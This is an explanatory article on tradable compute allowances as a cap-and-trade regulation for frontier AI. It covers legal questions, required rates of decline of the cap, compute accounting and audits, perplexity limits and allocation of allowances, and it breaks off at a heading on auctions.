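# Tradable compute allowances for frontier AI: how a cap would work and whether regulators can tighten it

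## What a tradable compute allowance is

A tradable compute allowance is a permit to use a set amount of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) within a set period. A regulator would issue allowances to the companies it licenses to build the most capable AI models, limit the total number, and let holders sell any they did not need. Economists call this cap-and-trade, and governments have used it for decades to reduce air pollution. For AI it exists only in proposals. Nobody knows how much computing power will be safe to permit in five years, so much of the scheme's value as a safety measure depends on whether the regulator can later cut or freeze allowances without owing compensation or breaking a legally binding promise.

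Suppose a regulator licenses three developers and sets a cap of 10,000 allowances for the coming year. Each allowance covers 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetical step, and the usual unit for the size of a training run). Developer A gets 5,000 allowances, B gets 3,000 and C gets 2,000. During the year, A finds that it needs 6,000 and C that it needs only 1,000, so C sells A 1,000 at an agreed price. At the end of the year, each developer surrenders (hands back to the regulator) one allowance for every 10²⁴ FLOP it used. The sale changes who uses the compute but leaves the total at 10,000 allowances, and C earns money by using less. A developer with too few allowances pays a penalty, which must be higher than the price of the missing allowances, or developers would have no reason to buy them.

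*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP and estimates that OpenAI uses about the same amount of compute each year to answer prompts. A's 6,000 allowances would cover roughly six training runs of that size and nothing else.

### Why regulators look to compute

"Compute" means computing power. The word can refer to the chips themselves or to the amount of calculation they perform, and an allowance counts the amount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the FLOP (floating-point operations) used in a training run to the distance a car travels, and a chip's FLOP per second to the car's speed. Training a model takes an enormous amount of compute over a short time. Inference, which is running the finished model to answer users, takes little per request, but across hundreds of millions of users it can exceed training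 by several orders of magnitude.

AI developers need compute, data and algorithms, and compute is much easier to regulate than the other two. People can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model and send it anywhere, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because suppliers can refuse to sell someone chips. Regulators can also measure how much compute is used and verify reports of it. A handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips, so governments can focus their monitoring on a few companies.

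The metering partly exists already. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* points out that cloud providers log and bill each chip's usage by the hour, whereas judging what a model can do involves a good deal of opinion. Training a leading model costs at least millions of dollars, so a rule that applies only to very large amounts of compute does not affect universities, small companies or individual researchers.

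"Compute is not harm," Christoph writes, and a specialised model trained on little compute can still be dangerous. A fixed cap also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that algorithmic improvements in language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, a cap left unchanged for three years would end up allowing models that would have needed sixteen times as much compute at the start, so a regulator that wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to keep lowering the cap.

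### Thresholds and licences

Lawmakers have so far used compute mostly to decide whom a rule covers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first one in force, at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate it and report incidents. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold the same year, but the governor vetoed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update the number.

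A licence goes further. It is official permission that a developer needs to train or release a covered frontier AI model, where frontier AI means the most capable general models of the day. The state can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or take it away. Registration is easily confused with licensing but is weaker. New York began registering large AI developers in November 2026. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must sign up by 1 January, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, which are duties to disclose rather than to get permission first. Federal proposals in June 2026 included a blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places in the same week.

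A licensing law also has to specify whether it licenses companies, models or training runs. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that a statute on frontier AI should target large developers rather than models or uses. The paper is not about allowances, but targeting developers suits an allowance system because someone has to hold an allowance, sell it and answer for a shortfall, and a company can do all three.

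A compute allowance limits how much compute a company may use, much as a wartime petrol coupon limited how much fuel a driver could burn. A licence, like a driving licence, determines whether the holder may do something at all. A government could in principle adopt either without the other, but most of what follows assumes both, because licensing gives the regulator a closed list of companies whose compute it must count.

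### What an allowance is not

A threshold does not limit the amount of compute developers can use. In the EU, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has extra obligations, but once it meets them it may train a model ten times larger, and then another. Under an allowance scheme, each extra unit of compute uses up a permit that no one else can then use. The two are easy to combine, as in Christoph's proposal, where a threshold determines which training runs need allowances.

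A hard limit on a single training run forbids any run above a stated size but doesn't restrict the number of runs, so thirty developers could each train a model just under the limit. A cap on allowances fixes the total, but a rich developer could buy most of the year's allowances and use them for one run larger than any before it. A regulator who fears the single largest model more than the sum of all of them would also need a limit on the size of each run or on how many allowances one company may hold. A limit on how a company divides its own compute, such as the 15 per cent cap on work to improve capabilities in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is different again because it restricts a share of compute and gives the company no allowances to sell.

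A tax on compute sets a price and leaves companies to choose the quantity, while a cap sets the quantity and leaves the market to find the price. For a single company the two can look identical, and Bornstein and Bedi's model makes it easy to see why. Let x be the FLOP a company uses. More compute improves its models with diminishing returns, so they write the remaining error as x^(−k), where k is some positive number. Running costs are ax, where a is the cost of one FLOP. The company does best at

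x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now require an allowance for every FLOP and let allowances trade at a price b. Each FLOP then costs the company a + b, because an allowance it uses is one it cannot sell, and its best choice drops to

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

A tax of b per FLOP would give the same answer. The number of allowances the company initially received does not appear in the formula. It determines only whether the company ends up buying or selling allowances, and so how well off the scheme leaves it.

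Allowances differ from a tax once the regulator fixes the total. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, in arbitrary units, an unregulated company uses 10 units of compute, and a tax of 0.01 reduces that to about 7. If the regulator instead issues allowances for only 5 units per company, and all companies are alike, the allowance price must rise to 0.03 before companies choose to use only 5 units each. If compute then becomes more valuable to every company, taxed companies use more of it, while capped companies pay more for the same amount. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use less compute under their scheme, but the proof takes the allowance price, b, as given and above zero. If a regulator issues more allowances than companies want, b falls to zero and the scheme no longer reduces compute use.

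An export quota limits where chips go. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have capped many countries' imports of advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports. The replacement regulation requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips calculate. Because rules like these apply to chips crossing a border, they don't limit an American developer training a model in Texas on chips it already owns. An exporter with a licence also cannot sell its unused permission to a rival.

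A compute futures contract lets traders gain or lose money as the price of renting chips changes. CME Group (2026), which runs the Chicago derivatives exchanges, announced two such contracts in August, tied to indexes of the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each contract represents one month's rent of one chip. A developer that expects rents to rise could buy contracts and use the gain to offset its higher bills. CME planned to open trading on 5 October 2026, but The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in September that the US futures regulator would not approve the contracts in time. Futures don't limit anyone's use of compute. Buying a contract gives no right to run a chip, and the number of contracts can grow as long as traders find someone to take the other side. People are still likely to confuse futures with allowances, because both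 involve trading "compute" and because a market in allowances would probably lead to its own futures, as the carbon market has.

### Cap-and-trade before AI

The Canadian economist John Dales set out the idea in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). A public board would decide how much waste a region's waters could take each year, issue transferable rights adding up to that amount, and require everyone who discharged waste to hold enough rights to cover it. The appeal was that the board would not need to know each factory's cleanup costs. Factories that could clean up cheaply would do so and sell their spare rights to those that could not.

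The US Congress applied the idea nationally in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act to reduce power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain. Each allowance let its holder emit one ton. Operators received most allowances free, could trade them or bank them (keep them for a later year), and from 1995 had to surrender one for every ton they emitted. Bornstein and Bedi rely on a 2003 review by the economist Robert Stavins, which found that such systems had reduced pollution at low cost. They also distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, in which companies earn credits for emitting less than a baseline. Credit programmes have no cap, and each new company that beats the baseline adds credits, so total pollution can rise even when every participant complies.

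In the early years of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Subsidies for wind and solar power also reduced those emissions over the same years, so the cap was not the only cause. Still, the European case is evidence that a regulator can tighten a cap that started too loose, even after trading has begun. Whether a regulator could do the same with compute allowances depends on what the law says when it first issues them.

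### The proposals of 2026

Three proposals published in 2026 apply cap-and-trade to AI for different purposes. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School writing for the World Economic Forum, wants to improve safety. He would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and weight the permits by risk, so that a developer with stronger safeguards needs fewer permits for the same run. Because a company can save money by being safer, he expects safety work to become an ordinary business cost that companies compete to reduce.

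Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more efficient and widen access to it. Their allowances are measured in units of electrical power and cover only inference, because they consider a cap on training too harsh on research. Small, efficient companies would earn money by selling spare allowances to large, wasteful ones. The scheme would limit AI only loosely. Each company would get allowances in proportion to the FLOP it uses, so the total would grow with the industry. This would reward companies for using less power per operation but do little to limit the number of operations.

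*Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends, rather than forecasts, an international deal led by the United States and China that would use a cap to slow the approach to superintelligence. In a summary for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap-and-trade system that limits the growth of compute and pays citizens a dividend from the proceeds. The dividend would be a way to share the gains from AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey other such schemes, including basic incomes and taxes on capital, alongside compute permits in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They argue that once machines can do all essential work, physical capital such as chips and robots will be the scarce input and will collect nearly all the income. If they are right, an allowance could become one of a company's most valuable assets,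 and the company would strongly resist a cut.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have such a scheme in force. Governments do have thresholds, disclosure duties and export licences, but none of these puts a tradable limit on a developer's total compute.

### Three legal questions

In the invented example, suppose the regulator learns something alarming and cuts next year's cap from 10,000 allowances to 7,000. A gets 3,500 allowances, but it had expected 5,000 again and borrowed to build a data centre on that basis. Lenders already worry about this kind of risk. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note on the November export rule, warns them that licensing constraints can reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of their collateral. A goes to court, where the outcome depends on three separate questions.

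The court would ask whether the regulator had the power to make the cut. A regulator can do only what its statute permits, and a law that lets it issue allowances may not let it reduce them, or may require a long procedure or particular evidence first. If the regulator lacked the power, the court would overturn the cut, however good the reasons for it.

A may also claim that the allowance was its property. American constitutional law requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and sometimes when regulation goes so far that it amounts to a taking. The European Convention on Human Rights protects "possessions" under its own rules. An allowance that a company can buy, sell and borrow against looks much like property, even if the statute that created it defines it otherwise. A regulator with full power to cut the allowance could therefore still owe A compensation.

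A may also argue that the state promised not to cut the allowance. The promise might be in the statute, a contract, A's licence, an investment treaty if A's owners are foreign, or an official's assurance that the cap would hold until 2035. Such a claim can succeed even if the allowance is not property. The state may have made the promise years before anyone knew what the models would be able to do.

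## What the allowance measures and how fast the cap must fall

The hypothetical regulator cut its cap by 30 per cent after learning something alarming. If algorithms keep improving at the pace researchers have measured, a regulator would need to cut the cap by about 60 per cent every year just to keep it equally strict. A court, or a bank that had lent against the allowances, would probably view such a standing rule differently from a single emergency cut. The size of the yearly cut depends on how fast algorithms improve and on what an allowance counts.

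### What an allowance could count

The thresholds in existing laws mostly count the FLOP used to train a single model, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also lists measures from New York and Michigan that rely on training compute or development cost. A FLOP count depends on which operations are treated as training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for this, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long pass over a huge body of text that produces the basic model. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute a developer spends on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. California's vetoed bill would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

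A per-run count covers the giant runs behind frontier models. Unless runs are defined broadly, it misses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Much of that compute is used to generate the attempts, which looks like ordinary inference in a log. The count also misses the many small experiments researchers run to find better algorithms, and all the compute used to serve customers. In distillation, a developer trains a cheap model on a stronger model's answers, and the count for the cheap model leaves out the compute used to build the stronger one. A cloud provider can check how many chips ran and for how long, but usually only the developer knows which of those hours belonged to the same run.

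If the regulator counts every chip-hour a developer uses, it doesn't have to decide where a training run begins and ends. Reinforcement learning, small runs and inference all use up the allowance. Chips differ in speed, so the regulator needs a common unit, such as the "H100-equivalents" that Larsen and Dean use, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. One allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP in the invented scheme would therefore cover about 280,000 H100-hours at full speed, which is 32 chips running all year. Chips rarely reach full speed, so converting hours to FLOP at the maximum rate would overstate what developers had used. Measuring the real rate would require closer inspection.

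Cloud providers' bills would show the chip-hours used, and an auditor could read the logs of a developer that owns its data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. But a cap on total chip-hours limits running a chatbot as tightly as training the next model, and a developer can stay within it while moving hours from customers to research. The cap also does not address distillation from another developer's model.

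Counting the chips a company owns is simpler still, because a few firms make the chips and data centres are hard to hide. But this measures how much computing those chips could do, not how the company used them. It also misses rented chips, such as those Chinese companies use in overseas data centres. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that chips in overseas data centres provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of what Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models.

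The remaining option is to count the share of its compute that a developer spends on making models more capable. This directly measures the activity a safety regulator cares about, and it includes reinforcement learning, experiments and small runs. It is also the hardest option to verify. An electricity bill doesn't show whether a chip-hour was spent on dangerous research or on answering emails, so someone has to go inside the company and sort the jobs by purpose.

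### The AI Futures Project's accounting

Larsen and Dean set out a way to do that sorting in November 2026, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also link to their code and datasets, and to any further jobs or AI agents they started.

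The company would then convert the hours to a common unit and use both AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. It would also estimate how much of its hardware sat idle. Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute as compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also helps safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and running AI systems internally for any of these purposes. Compute that serves customers counts too if the company later trains on the results. They concede that capabilities compute is hard to define crisply, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute outside the definition.

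The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Each report would include the company's methods, its conversion rates, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. To deter false reports, Larsen and Dean would start by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to a document that carries real liability, such as the company's financial filings.

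In their example, a company spends about 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities, including the customer compute that feeds back into training. Serving customers takes 19 per cent, and safeguards and other research take 4 per cent each. After reallocation, capabilities work falls to about 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. Their delay estimate is for a stricter version, which caps capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027. They think this would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating rate, by roughly a year. They are not very confident in any given detail, and they think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the time to set up a more durable regime, such as Plan A.

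Larsen and Dean say that their baseline method is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, since companies under a binding limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the margin of error to about 6 per cent even then. If they mean six points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than a 15 per cent cap allows.

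An audit can go wrong because the log omits some compute, someone mislabels a job, or executives lie. It can also go wrong without any plan to deceive, as staff come to favour whichever label keeps a project going. These problems affect more than percentage caps. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research, even one that never mentions compute, depends on knowing what all the chips are doing, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Tradable allowances have the same problem, since a developer that can hide its use can also sell the allowances it should have surrendered.

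Closer checks can expose secrets. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control and AI, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1963 partly because Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate rather than a seismologist's calculation, and inspections also gave the other side chances to spy. Similarly, an auditor who reads a developer's code to classify its jobs learns its trade secrets. A legislature would have to decide whether a six-point error is acceptable and how much access to demand to reduce it.

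### Why a percentage cap leaves growth alone

A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities doesn't limit the amount. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute spends 66 on capabilities and must cut that to 15 per cent of its total. If its total compute doubles every year, it can spend 66 units on capabilities again in a little over two years without exceeding the cap. If the total quadruples every year, it can do so in about 13 months.

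Better algorithms shorten the wait. Suppose total compute doubles each year and each unit also does three times as much useful work, so the effective total grows sixfold. The company then recovers its old level of effective capabilities compute in about ten months. After that, its effective capabilities compute grows as fast as it did before the cap but stays about ten months behind where it would have been. This rough calculation is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The benefit of the cap is therefore a one-time delay, unless the percentage keeps falling.

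Each doubling of compute gives developers roughly the same gain in capability, which is why such a large cut delays them so little. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this point to reassure American readers that their companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground to China than readers might expect. The same point should worry a regulator that wants the cut to slow AI development.

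Colleagues of Larsen and Dean have suggested tighter versions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety work, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors would not need to tell safety work from capabilities work. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the percentages.

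Another option is a deployment lag, under which a company could automate its AI research only with models that were, say, at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate a percentage cap as similarly good or slightly better than a lag, with low confidence. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately while the lag has more effect over time.

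The obvious fix for a tradable scheme is to issue allowances for a fixed number of capabilities chip-hours and leave chip-hours spent serving customers outside the cap. The cap would then limit capabilities work however many chips companies bought, without affecting users of existing models. The regulator would still need an audit like Larsen and Dean's to know which hours required an allowance, so the difficulty of classifying them would remain.

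### The required rate of decline

Let C be the physical compute that the cap allows in a year. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the base year, so that if A rises to 3, one FLOP does the work of three base-year FLOP. Effective compute is the product of the two:

E = C × A.

Suppose A grows by a factor a each year. After t years it equals aᵗ, and to keep E at its starting level the regulator must set

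C = C₀ / aᵗ,

where C₀ is the first year's cap. Each year it multiplies the cap by 1/a, a cut of 1 − 1/a. When a is 3 the cut is 67 per cent, and when a is 6 it is 83 per cent.

The best-known estimate of a comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* found that the compute language models needed to reach the same score on standard text-prediction tests halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The table applies those figures, the nine-month doubling from the previous section and the two round values of a to the invented cap of 10,000 allowances.

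| Time for efficiency to double | Growth per year (a) | Yearly cut that holds E constant | Allowances left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 45% | 1,680 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 60% | 625 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 65% | 440 |
| 7.6 months | 3 | 67% | 370 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 81% | 70 |
| 4.6 months | 6 | 83% | 46 |

Even the slowest decline in the table is far faster than other cap-and-trade schemes have required. The EU's carbon cap, for example, falls by a little over 4 per cent of a fixed baseline each year.

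These estimates stop in 2023, and a may have risen since. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's text-prediction scores improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, so the improvement reflects both C and A and can't be used to isolate a. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI systems could produce an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. A value of 6, which is unmeasured but lies just above the top of Ho and colleagues' range, is a reasonable bad case to plan for.

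The cap might itself reduce a, because developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute, and a cap that shrank by two-thirds a year would limit those experiments. If a fell to 1.5, an annual cut of 33 per cent would be enough. It would be rash to count on this, because existing ideas would continue to produce gains for a while and researchers outside the scheme would keep publishing new ones.

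A regulator could also let effective compute grow by a factor *g* each year by multiplying the cap by *g/a*. With *a* at 3 and *g* at 2, the cap falls 33 per cent a year. Even freezing the cap would slow growth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. With *a* at 3, effective compute per model was growing by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. With physical compute flat, it would grow by a factor of three.

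If the regulator misjudges *a*, the error compounds every year. If it assumes *a* is 3 and the true value is 6, effective compute doubles every year and is eight times the intended level after three years. If the true value is 2, the cap is about 70 per cent tighter than intended after three years, and developers will complain with good reason. A schedule of cuts fixed in law ten years ahead would suit investors, but it would almost certainly be much too loose or much too tight. The regulator needs to re-estimate *a* every year or so and change the cap to match.

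### Holding E constant may not hold capability constant

Effective compute is a useful simplification, but it misses a good deal of recent improvement. Ho and colleagues measured progress in predicting text, which is mostly progress in pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model came out almost three years after the first and was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason step by step before answering. A regulator that had held pre-training effective compute constant over those years would have prevented very little of that progress.

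The allowance also covers only one year's compute, but a developer can keep training last year's model. Three years of constant effective compute could therefore go into one continuously improved model.

Developers can also gain capabilities by learning from more advanced ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Some of the help comes from distillation, and some from methods that the leaders have already proven and published, which let followers do more with the same compute. A developer under the cap would get the same help if a more advanced model existed outside it, and its capabilities would then rise faster than its effective compute.

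### Is compute a good enough stand-in for risk?

The case against builds on Christoph's point that compute is not harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes a model's error in predicting text, which falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, from its ability to do useful or harmful things, which can arrive in jumps. Early, smaller versions of GPT-3 were very poor at arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers reply that the jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring, and that a finer score would show gradual improvement. But people often care about pass or fail, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If dangerous abilities do arrive in jumps, a small increase in the cap could matter a great deal or not at all, and the regulator would not know which beforehand.

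Defenders of compute accept most of this. Heim and Koessler, whom *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* quotes, note that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and that developers can measure it before anybody knows what the model can do. They mainly have thresholds in mind, though, and a proxy that is good enough to trigger an inspection may not be good enough to ration an industry. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer fills in some forms. An allowance scheme uses the same number to limit how much work happens at all, so an error either stops harmless work or lets dangerous work through.

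Rival designs are meant to target risk directly. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer to define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and to push companies away from the riskiest research only when they cross one. They want interventions to target only development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A cap on total chip-hours fails both tests, while a cap on capabilities chip-hours comes closer to meeting them.

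Lifland and colleagues regard limits on compute as imperfect proxies for risk. In the long run, they would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk, with a legal maximum such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. But they admit that risk assessment is subjective, which makes it easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse. It is hard to imagine a court reviewing whether a company's monthly risk was 0.8 or 1.2 per cent, whereas two auditors with the same logs should get similar totals for chip-hours, even if they disagree about how to label them. Compute seems good enough for slowing the whole field, but it is poor at distinguishing one company's dangerous project from another's harmless one.

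### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested limiting how well models predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

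log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, and a lower score means better prediction. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 per cent, and 0.76 means 47 per cent. Pachocki expects more new abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

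The score's advantage over a compute cap is that it reflects better pre-training algorithms. A regulator that set a floor of 0.70 would avoid the difficulty with C, which must be lowered each year to keep pace with algorithms. The floor would cover a model that reached 0.70 on a tenth of the usual compute.

A limit based on perplexity would miss most of what happens after pre-training. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, which sets a floor on perplexity, and nobody knows how high that floor is. As scores approach it, ever smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit that looks cautious could be quite loose. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects a measurement artefact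 in the shape of OpenAI's curve, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

Comparing companies is also difficult because scores depend on the test text and on how the software divides it into tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and divided the text the same way. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead, which would account for different ways of dividing text. A regulator would also need a secret test set, since a developer could train on the test text and raise its score without improving its model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date for one.

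Companies could not trade perplexity, because a developer that stays well above the floor has no unused quantity to sell. But a regulator running an allowance scheme could still use it. Each year the regulator could measure how much compute the best available methods need to reach a fixed score, and use the fall in that number to update its estimate of a. Ho and colleagues worked out their figure in much the same way. The regulator would have to run the tests itself, because companies would know that reporting better algorithms meant a deeper cut in their allowances.

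## How allowances are handed out and traded

The invented regulator gave developer A half of the allowances and developer C a fifth. A real regulator would have to defend such a split, because the allowances could be worth billions of dollars and the companies that did badly would contest it. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, the split affects only how well off each company is. The split would also affect how much compute companies use if they could earn more allowances by using more, or if one company were big enough to move the price, and both are likely in AI.

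### Past use

The simplest method gives each company a fraction of the compute it used before the scheme began. Bornstein and Bedi write this as

A = γH,

where A is the company's allowances, H is its past use and γ is the fraction, say 0.8. The regulator needs only records to apply the formula, and established companies tend to accept it because they get most of what they need free. Congress did something similar for sulphur dioxide, when it based power stations' allowances largely on the fuel they had burned in the mid-1980s.

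Past use is a worse basis for allocating allowances to AI companies than to power stations, because AI companies grow very fast while power stations burn roughly the same amount of fuel each year. If a company's compute quadruples every year, records from two years ago show a sixteenth of what it uses now, and a company founded last year has no records at all. Using newer records could encourage waste. If a regulator announces that for five years it will issue allowances worth 80 per cent of next year's use, each chip-hour that a company wastes next year earns it four chip-hours of allowances. The regulator therefore has to use records from before companies expected a scheme, and these may be badly out of date.

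### Benchmarks

Bornstein and Bedi want to reward efficient companies instead. They would give each company

A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output, measured in FLOP of inference. B is the benchmark, the power that a FLOP ought to take, and C is an "assistance factor" that the regulator can set differently for each company. Suppose two companies each ran 10 units of inference, with B and C both equal to 1, so that each gets 10 allowances. One has better chips and needs only half an allowance per unit, so it surrenders 5 and can sell the other 5. Its rival needs one and a half per unit, or 15 in total, so it must buy those 5 to keep running as before.

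If E is the power a company needs per FLOP, its allowances let it run

F = A/E = O × C × B/E.

A company at the benchmark, with C at 1, may therefore run as much inference as it did before. The regulator would also keep updating O, and Bornstein and Bedi cite the European Union's rolling two-year average as an example. A company that runs an extra unit of inference this year surrenders an allowance for it but gets most of one back later, so the price of allowances barely discourages the extra inference.

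Their proof that companies use less compute leaves this feedback out. In the model, a company chooses x, the FLOP it uses, and y, the FLOP it sells, to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F.

The model assumes that a company's allocation F stays the same whatever the company does, and that no company is large enough to affect the price b. It covers a single year, so companies cannot bank allowances, and it holds each company's efficiency constant even though the scheme is meant to improve it. The result holds for a scheme with fixed allocations, which is not what Bornstein and Bedi propose.

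The simulations also show that a company with enough allowances ends up better off than it would be with no scheme, but this can't be true of every company at once. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, a company gains only if it receives more than about 8.3 units, and it would use only 7.1. If every company received 8.3, all would try to sell and the price would collapse. If each received 7.1, none would trade and all would be slightly worse off than with no scheme.

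Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances away because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". Free allowances prevent this only if a company loses them when it leaves. Users can also switch to AI services that society cannot monitor. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how people move between these services and ones that society can monitor when policy changes their relative cost. In some conditions in the model, the policy backfires and speeds uncontrolled spread. A cap on inference would raise the cost of monitored services, so it carries this risk more directly than a cap on training.

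A safety regulator could still use benchmarks if it scaled every company's allocation by the same factor so that the total matched the cap. The EU does this when companies qualify for more free carbon permits than it has available.

### Auctions

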